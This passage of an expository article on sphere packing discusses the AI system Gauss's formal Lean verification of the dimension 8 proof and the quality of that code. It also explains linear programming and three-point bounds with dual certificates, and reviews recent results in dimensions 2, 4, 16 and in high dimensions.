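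Math, Inc. reports the team's own estimate that dimension 8 would have taken six more months with existing tools. The Live Science opinion piece *AI just verified a proof that earned one of math's most prestigious prizes* argues that the code gives more certainty than referees could reach unaided. That is true, but it is a weak argument for this theorem, because the proof is short and many experts had read it.

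Speed matters more for proofs that nobody has read. In October 2026 OpenAI released AI-written solutions to 377 open problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, about half of them already had formal proofs in Lean. The checks had found no errors by the model, but in a handful of cases they revealed mistakes in the existing literature. People could not have formalized that much mathematics in the time available. The dimension 24 proof was an early sign that a machine could do such work from a research paper, and this seems a better argument for Gauss's run than any added confidence in the Leech lattice result. Avigad has since become more hopeful. In his August essay *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (Avigad 2026), he argues that the successes of automated provers obscure a broader view of what AI can do for mathematics.

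### Code that is hard to reuse

The maintainers admire the scale of Gauss's code but do not want to keep it as it is. Some proofs are hundreds of lines long, which makes them slow to compile and hard to repair when Lean changes. The code also proves trivial facts, or special cases of theorems that Mathlib already contains. It often repeats a pattern where a person would have written one general lemma.

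In her talk, Viazovska showed that the proof of Poisson summation spreads over about 80 declarations in five folders. One declaration proves that a cube is measurable, meaning it has a well-defined volume, and another then proves a weaker property that follows immediately from the first. She also showed a lemma stating that 4 = 2 + 2, which Gauss had inserted in a file about theta functions.

A subtler problem is that Gauss added most of its definitions without proving their basic properties. People who add a definition to a library usually prove these too, so that others can use it without relying on its details. Birkbeck found one exception, a definition of the width of a cusp, which measures the period of a modular form. It came with a few lemmas, but Mathlib already had a more general version.

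Math, Inc. accepts that a proof which compiles "is not the end of the story" and has promised to help with the editing. The team found that shortening the code from 80,000 lines to 60,000 was harder than generating it. They take this as a sign that the next challenge for such systems is writing code that others can reuse.

### Reports of errors in the papers

Some news reports credit Gauss with finding a mistake. AI Radar's *Formal Verification of the Fields Medal via AI* says that Gauss found and corrected a typo in the published paper on dimension 8. The claim is plausible but has no primary source, and the announcement by Math, Inc., the maintainers' history and the team's paper do not mention any such correction. Scientific American says more generally that the company's systems can correct minor errors in papers, but gives no example from sphere packing.

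The plus sign in front of b in the published paper's formula for g is an error that a formal proof would have to correct. It may be the typo in question, which AI Radar does not identify.

The text that accompanies a formal proof can have errors of its own. The team's paper repeats the plus sign, and it also prints one of the two modular form inequalities as

0 < φ₀(z) + (36/π²)·ψS(z) on the imaginary axis.

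At z = i the right side is about 1082 − 2011 = −928, so the inequality sign should point the other way. None of this affects the theorem. Lean would reject a proof of the inequality as printed, but it checks only the formal proof, not the text of the paper.

### The code in late 2026

Three days after the announcement, a visitor found that the proof of the main theorem was still "sorry" in the project's main branch, the official version of the code. The complete proof was in a separate proposal, number 341, where the team has archived it. When Viazovska gave her talk some months later, the proposal and the main branch were still separate. She said the team was cleaning up Gauss's code with other AI tools and merging it piece by piece. When the same result has both a human-written and a machine-written proof, the team normally prefers the human one, as a courtesy to people who gave their time.

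The team had not yet looked at the code for dimension 24. Scientific American reports that it has been verified. Both can be true, since a program can check a proof that no mathematician has read. Viazovska expects the work on dimension 8 to help with the dimension 24 code, because the two papers have a similar structure.

Work on the repository has continued. Reservoir (2026), an index of Lean packages, lists a version from 25 November that builds with a release candidate of Lean 4.37. The listing doesn't show how much of Gauss's proof had reached the main branch by then.

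## Other dimensions: how far the linear programming bound reaches

The linear programming bound gives the exact packing density in dimensions 1, 8 and 24. A proof that OpenAI released in October 2026 makes it possible to add dimension 2 to this list. In many other dimensions, mathematicians have proved that no function can bring the bound down to the density of the best known packing.

### How to rule out a magic function

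A failed search for a magic function proves little, since a better function might exist. Proving that no magic function exists requires a limit that applies to every admissible function.

Distribute mass over n-dimensional space, with mass 1 at the origin, none elsewhere within distance r, and any non-negative amounts farther out. Call this distribution μ. Suppose that its Fourier transform μ̂ is also non-negative and has a point mass c at the origin. If f is zero or negative beyond r and f̂ is never negative, then

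f(0) ≥ ∫ f dμ = ∫ f̂ dμ̂ ≥ c·f̂(0).

The theorem's bound is f(0)/f̂(0) times the volume of a ball of radius r/2, so it is at least c times that volume. Stretching f doesn't change its bound, so this limit applies to every f. The distribution μ is a dual certificate.

Every lattice Λ provides a certificate, with mass 1 at each lattice point. By Poisson summation c = 1/vol(Λ), and the limit is the density of the lattice packing. This limit adds nothing new, since an upper bound can't be lower than a density that some packing attains. The interesting certificates meet the same conditions without coming from any packing. Salmon (2026), in *Linear Programming Bounds for Fibered Sphere Packings*, proves for a wider class of such problems that a best function and a best certificate both exist and give the same number. So if the bound is not exact, some certificate proves that it isn't.

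Modular forms are a good source of certificates. Let g = 1 + a₁q + a₂q² + … be a form of weight n/2 for a subgroup of the modular group, with no negative coefficients. Spreading mass aₘ evenly over the sphere of radius √(2m) for each m, with a₀ = 1, gives a distribution. The integral of e^(πi|x|²z) against this distribution is g(z), so the substitution z → −1/z gives the distribution's Fourier transform. If the resulting series also has no negative coefficients, g provides a certificate, and c is the constant term of that series.

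A small case in dimension 16 can be done by hand. Take combinations of E4(z)², E4(z)E4(2z) and E4(2z)² that start with 1 and have no term in q, so that r = 2. These are

g = α·E4(z)² − 2α·E4(z)E4(2z) + (1 + α)·E4(2z)²,

and the transformed series begins

(1/256)·[(1 + 225α) + (480 − 7200α)q^(1/2) + …].

A larger α gives a larger c, but the second coefficient is negative once α exceeds 1/15. The best value is therefore c = 1/16, which gives g = 1 + 4320q² + …, the theta series of the Barnes–Wall lattice. This lattice is the densest known packing in dimension 16, so the certificate only reproduces a known density.

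Smaller subgroups have larger spaces of modular forms. Cohn and Nicholas Triantafillou optimized over these spaces and proved that the linear programming bound is far above the best known densities in dimensions 12, 16, 20, 28 and 32. *A dual linear programming bound for sphere packing in dimension 36* (Jumagulov, 2026) uses the same method with forms of weight 18.

Rupert Li's certificates do not need modular forms. He puts all the mass on a fine grid and repeats it periodically, which leaves finitely many unknowns and inequalities for a computer to handle. His certificates cover dimensions 3 to 13 except 8. In particular, they show that the linear programming bound cannot solve the packing problem in dimensions 3, 4 or 5.

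Matthew de Courcy-Ireland, Maria Dostert and Viazovska treated dimension 6 with modular forms of weight 3. Because the weight is odd, the transformation rule for these forms includes extra signs. Their certificate shows that the linear programming bound is at least 0.41095, about 10 percent above the density of the best known packing, the lattice E6.

The table compares the best known lattices with numerical values of the linear programming bound. The bounds up to dimension 16 are listed in Tutunov, Maraval and colleagues (2025), *Model-Based and Sample-Efficient AI-Assisted Math Discovery in Sphere Packing*, and those for higher dimensions are in Zubrilina (2026), *Improved lattice-packing bounds in small dimensions*.

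| Dimension | Best known lattice | Linear programming bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.61685 | 0.64771 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 0.37295 | 0.41767 | 1.12 |
| 12 | 0.04945 | 0.08378 | 1.69 |
| 16 | 0.01471 | 0.0252 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 0.003226 | 0.007127 | 2.21 |
| 28 | 0.0000698 | 0.000505 | 7.2 |
| 32 | 0.0000110 | 0.000129 | 11.7 |
| 36 | 0.000000616 | 0.0000322 | 52 |

Non-lattice packings are denser in some of these dimensions, but not by enough to close the gap.

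### Dimension 2

The plane was long an odd case, because mathematicians knew the densest packing but could not prove that a magic function existed.

Viazovska's method does not carry over directly to the hexagonal lattice. In E8 the squared lengths are all the even numbers, so a single factor sin²(πr²/2) supplies every root. In the hexagonal lattice, the squared lengths, in units of the shortest one, are 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 12, 13 and so on. A sine factor with roots at all of these would also have roots at 2, 5 and 6, and a non-zero function and its Fourier transform probably cannot both have that many roots.

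The breakthrough came from the energy problem. Cohn and Kumar had conjectured that the hexagonal lattice, like E8 and the Leech lattice, is universally optimal. Leblé's *The hexagonal lattice is universally locally optimal* (November 2025) proved that the lattice is at least a local minimum of the energy among all point configurations. OpenAI then proved the full conjecture in a preprint dated 23 September 2026, which is in the repository the company opened on 6 October with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

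As Faulhuber and Petersen (2026) describe in *Uniqueness of the hexagonal lattice's universal optimality*, the proof constructs a radial Schwartz function f_t for every t > 0. This function makes the linear programming bound for energy exact, so f̂_t(0) − f_t(0) equals E_t, the hexagonal lattice's energy per particle for the potential e^(−πtr²).

The construction first produces the functions for t ≥ 1, where computer-certified estimates establish the signs. The Fourier transform then turns these functions into the ones for t < 1. Faulhuber and Petersen added a proof that if a periodic configuration has the same number of points per unit volume as the hexagonal lattice and matches its energy for even one t, it must be a copy of that lattice.

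They don't discuss the magic function for packing, but its existence follows from the energy functions and duality. Scale the hexagonal lattice to volume 1, so that its shortest vectors have length d ≈ 1.0746. Suppose the linear programming bound were not exact in the plane. After rescaling, there would be a certificate with c = 1 whose mass away from the origin, ν, lies entirely at distances of at least some d′ > d. Applying it to f_t gives

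∫ e^(−πt|x|²) dν ≥ ∫ f_t dν ≥ f̂_t(0) − f_t(0) = E_t ≥ 6e^(−πtd²),

where the 6 counts the shortest vectors. But the left side is at most a constant times e^(−πtd′²), which is smaller than the right side when t is large. This is a contradiction, so the bound is exact. By Salmon's theorem some function attains it, and that function is the magic function Cohn and Elkies conjectured in 2003. The argument gives no formula for it and does not show that it is a Schwartz function.

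### Using triples of centres

The linear programming bound uses only the distances between pairs of centres. In 2022 Cohn, de Laat and Andrew Salmon obtained better bounds by also using triples.

Their method uses two functions, f₁ of one vector and f₂ of two. For each centre x, it sums f₁(y − x) over all centres y, and f₂(y − x, z − x) over all ordered pairs of centres y and z within distance R of x. As before, f̂₁ is never negative. The function f₂ is positive definite, so its part of the sum is never negative. The average total per centre is therefore at least δ·f̂₁(0), where δ is the number of centres per unit volume.

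For an upper bound on the same total, sort its terms:

- The centre x itself gives f₁(0) + f₂(0, 0).
- Another centre, at position a relative to x, gives f₁(a) + 2f₂(0, a) + f₂(a, a), or only f₁(a) if it is farther away than R. The method requires these to be zero or negative.
- Two different centres at positions a and b give f₂(a, b), which must be zero or negative whenever a, b and a − b all have length at least r.

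Hence δ·f̂₁(0) ≤ f₁(0) + f₂(0, 0). Setting f₂ = 0 recovers the 2003 theorem. A nonzero f₂ allows f₁ to be positive at some distances beyond r, as long as f₂ offsets those positive values.

| Dimension | Linear programming | Three-point, 2022 | AI-assisted search, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64771 | 0.63610733 | 0.63610277 |
| 6 | 0.41767 | 0.41030328 | 0.4102905 |
| 12 | 0.08378 | 0.07971177 | 0.0797066 |
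| 16 | 0.0252 | 0.02499441 | 0.02492121 |

In dimension 4 the three-point bound closes more than a third of the gap between the linear programming bound and the best known packing, but in dimension 16 only about 2 percent. In dimension 6 the three-point bound is 0.41030, while the dual certificate shows that the linear programming bound cannot be lower than 0.41095. The linear programming bound in dimension 6 is therefore higher than the true maximum density, whether or not E6 is the best packing.

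Evaluating a three-point bound for one choice of r, R and the form of f₁ and f₂ can take days. Tutunov and colleagues automated the choice with one algorithm that picks r and R and another that assembles polynomials from seven building blocks, guided by predictions of which combinations are worth testing. The search improved the bounds in all twelve dimensions from 4 to 16 other than 8, by at most 0.3 percent. In dimension 8, where the answer is known, it came within 6 × 10⁻⁹ of the density of E8 without using modular forms. Zubrilina treats the search's bounds as numerical values and the 2022 bounds as rigorous.

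### A claimed solution in dimension 4

The densest known packing in dimension 4 is the D4 lattice packing, with density π²/16. *The Sphere Packing Problem in Dimension 4 and the Twenty-Four-Cell Conjecture* (Bhattacharjee, Bhattacharya and colleagues, September 2026) announces a proof that no packing is denser.

Their approach is closer to Hales's than to Viazovska's. The Voronoi cell of a centre consists of the points at least as close to that centre as to any other. For D4 with balls of radius 1, every cell is a regular 24-cell of volume 8. If no cell in any packing has a smaller volume, the density is at most (π²/2)/8 = π²/16. The paper divides the problem according to how many other balls touch the central one. For up to 22 contacts, it is enough to estimate how well the contact points cover the sphere. For 23, the paper uses a computer-checked semidefinite certificate. For 24, the maximum,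 the contacts must be arranged as in D4.

The paper reduces the problem to cells in which every neighbouring ball touches the central one, arguing that, for fixed directions, these cells are the smallest. This step most needs checking. Two neighbours that don't touch the central ball can be less than 60° apart as seen from its centre, and pulling both inwards until they touch it would make them overlap. The arguments for 22, 23 and 24 contacts all assume angles of at least 60°. This was also a major difficulty in dimension 3. Without independent confirmation, it seems safer to count dimension 4 as open.

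### Bounds for lattices and layers

Restricting the packings gives stronger results. Zubrilina's paper from October 2026 considers lattices only. Scale a lattice so that its shortest vectors have length 1, and call two vectors equivalent if their difference is twice a lattice vector. If v and w are equivalent and w is neither v nor −v, then (v + w)/2 and (v − w)/2 are non-zero lattice vectors, so v + w and v − w have length at least 2. Therefore

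2|v|² + 2|w|² = |v + w|² + |v − w|² ≥ 8,

and v and w can't both be shorter than √2. There are 2ⁿ − 1 classes other than that of the zero vector, and each contains at most one pair ±v shorter than √2.

Because the number of such short vectors is limited, f can be slightly positive at their lengths without ruining the bound. Zubrilina used GPT-6 Astra to explore the resulting linear programs and then checked the bounds in exact arithmetic. The new bounds improve on the earlier ones in 67 dimensions. The largest gain is in dimension 16, where the bound falls by 25 percent, from 0.0250 to 0.0187. The Barnes–Wall lattice in that dimension has density 0.0147. In dimension 9, Dutour Sikirić and van Woerden determined the densest lattice in a 2025 preprint, with density √2·π⁴/945 ≈ 0.1458. The general packing problem in that dimension is still open.

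Salmon considers packings made of parallel layers, following an idea of Conway and Sloane. These packings must stay the same when shifted by any vector of a fixed lattice L, called the fibre. In one result, Salmon reuses Viazovska's function to show that the Barnes–Wall lattice is the densest 16-dimensional packing with E8 as its fibre.

To see the geometry behind this result, let the balls have radius 1 and let the fibre be E8 enlarged by a factor of √2. Its shortest vectors then have length 2, its cells have volume 16, and every point of its eight-dimensional space is within √2 of a lattice point. Each layer lies over one point of the base, which is the other eight dimensions. Given two layers, we can choose a centre in each so that their positions along the fibre differ by at most √2. These centres are at least 2 apart, so the squared distance between their base points is at least 4 −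 2 = 2.

The base points are therefore the centres of an eight-dimensional packing with minimum distance √2. By Viazovska's theorem, there is at most one per unit volume, so there is at most 1/16 of a centre per unit volume in dimension 16. The Barnes–Wall lattice attains this bound. To prove the bound using functions, it is enough to apply the magic function for E8 to the base coordinates and ignore the fibre.

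When the base is one-dimensional and the fibre has dimension 7 or less, the tent function from the one-dimensional packing problem is enough in the cases Salmon studies. It shows, for example, that E8 is the densest packing in dimension 8 with fibre E7. Cohn and Rajagopal recently constructed new five-dimensional packings from layers of the three-dimensional lattice D3 and conjectured a maximum density for packings of this kind. Salmon used a dual certificate on a finite grid to prove that the linear programming bound for the layered problem is strictly greater than the conjectured value, so the bound can't prove the conjecture.

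### Very high dimensions

For large n, the main question is how fast the linear programming bound shrinks. It is at least as strong as Kabatiansky and Levenshtein's 1978 bound, which is about 2^(−0.599n). Dual certificates limit how much stronger it can be.

The simplest measure that limits the linear programming bound has mass 1 at the origin and constant density c outside a ball of radius r. Its Fourier transform is a point mass c at the origin plus the function 1 − c·û, where u equals 1 inside the ball and 0 outside. Since |û| is at most the ball's volume V, the transform is non-negative if c = 1/V. The linear programming bound is therefore at least the volume of a ball of radius r/2 divided by V, which is 2⁻ⁿ. Torquato and Stillinger added a thin shell of mass at distance r, which allows a larger c and raises this lower limit to about 2^(−0.779n). The best exponent from linear programming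 therefore had to lie between 0.599 and 0.779.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced new upper bounds on packing density "down to the Cohn–Elkies threshold", found by an internal version of Astra. The threshold is the best bound that any choice of f in the theorem can give. The announcement does not state the new exponent, but earlier numerical calculations of the linear programming bound in high dimensions suggested a limiting exponent of about 0.604. If this extrapolation is right, the bound has improved from about 2^(−0.599n) to about 2^(−0.604n), which would lower it by a factor of roughly 40 in dimension 1,000.

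The same model also found exponentially better bounds for binary codes and for points on high-dimensional spheres. It formalized the arguments for all ten results in Lean, and OpenAI says finding them cost roughly $2,000 in total. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the paper containing them is 249 pages long.

No choice of f can give a bound below the threshold, because dual certificates rule this out. Improving the exponent further requires information that the theorem does not use. Three-point bounds use such information, but Cohn, de Laat and Salmon calculated them only up to dimension 16.
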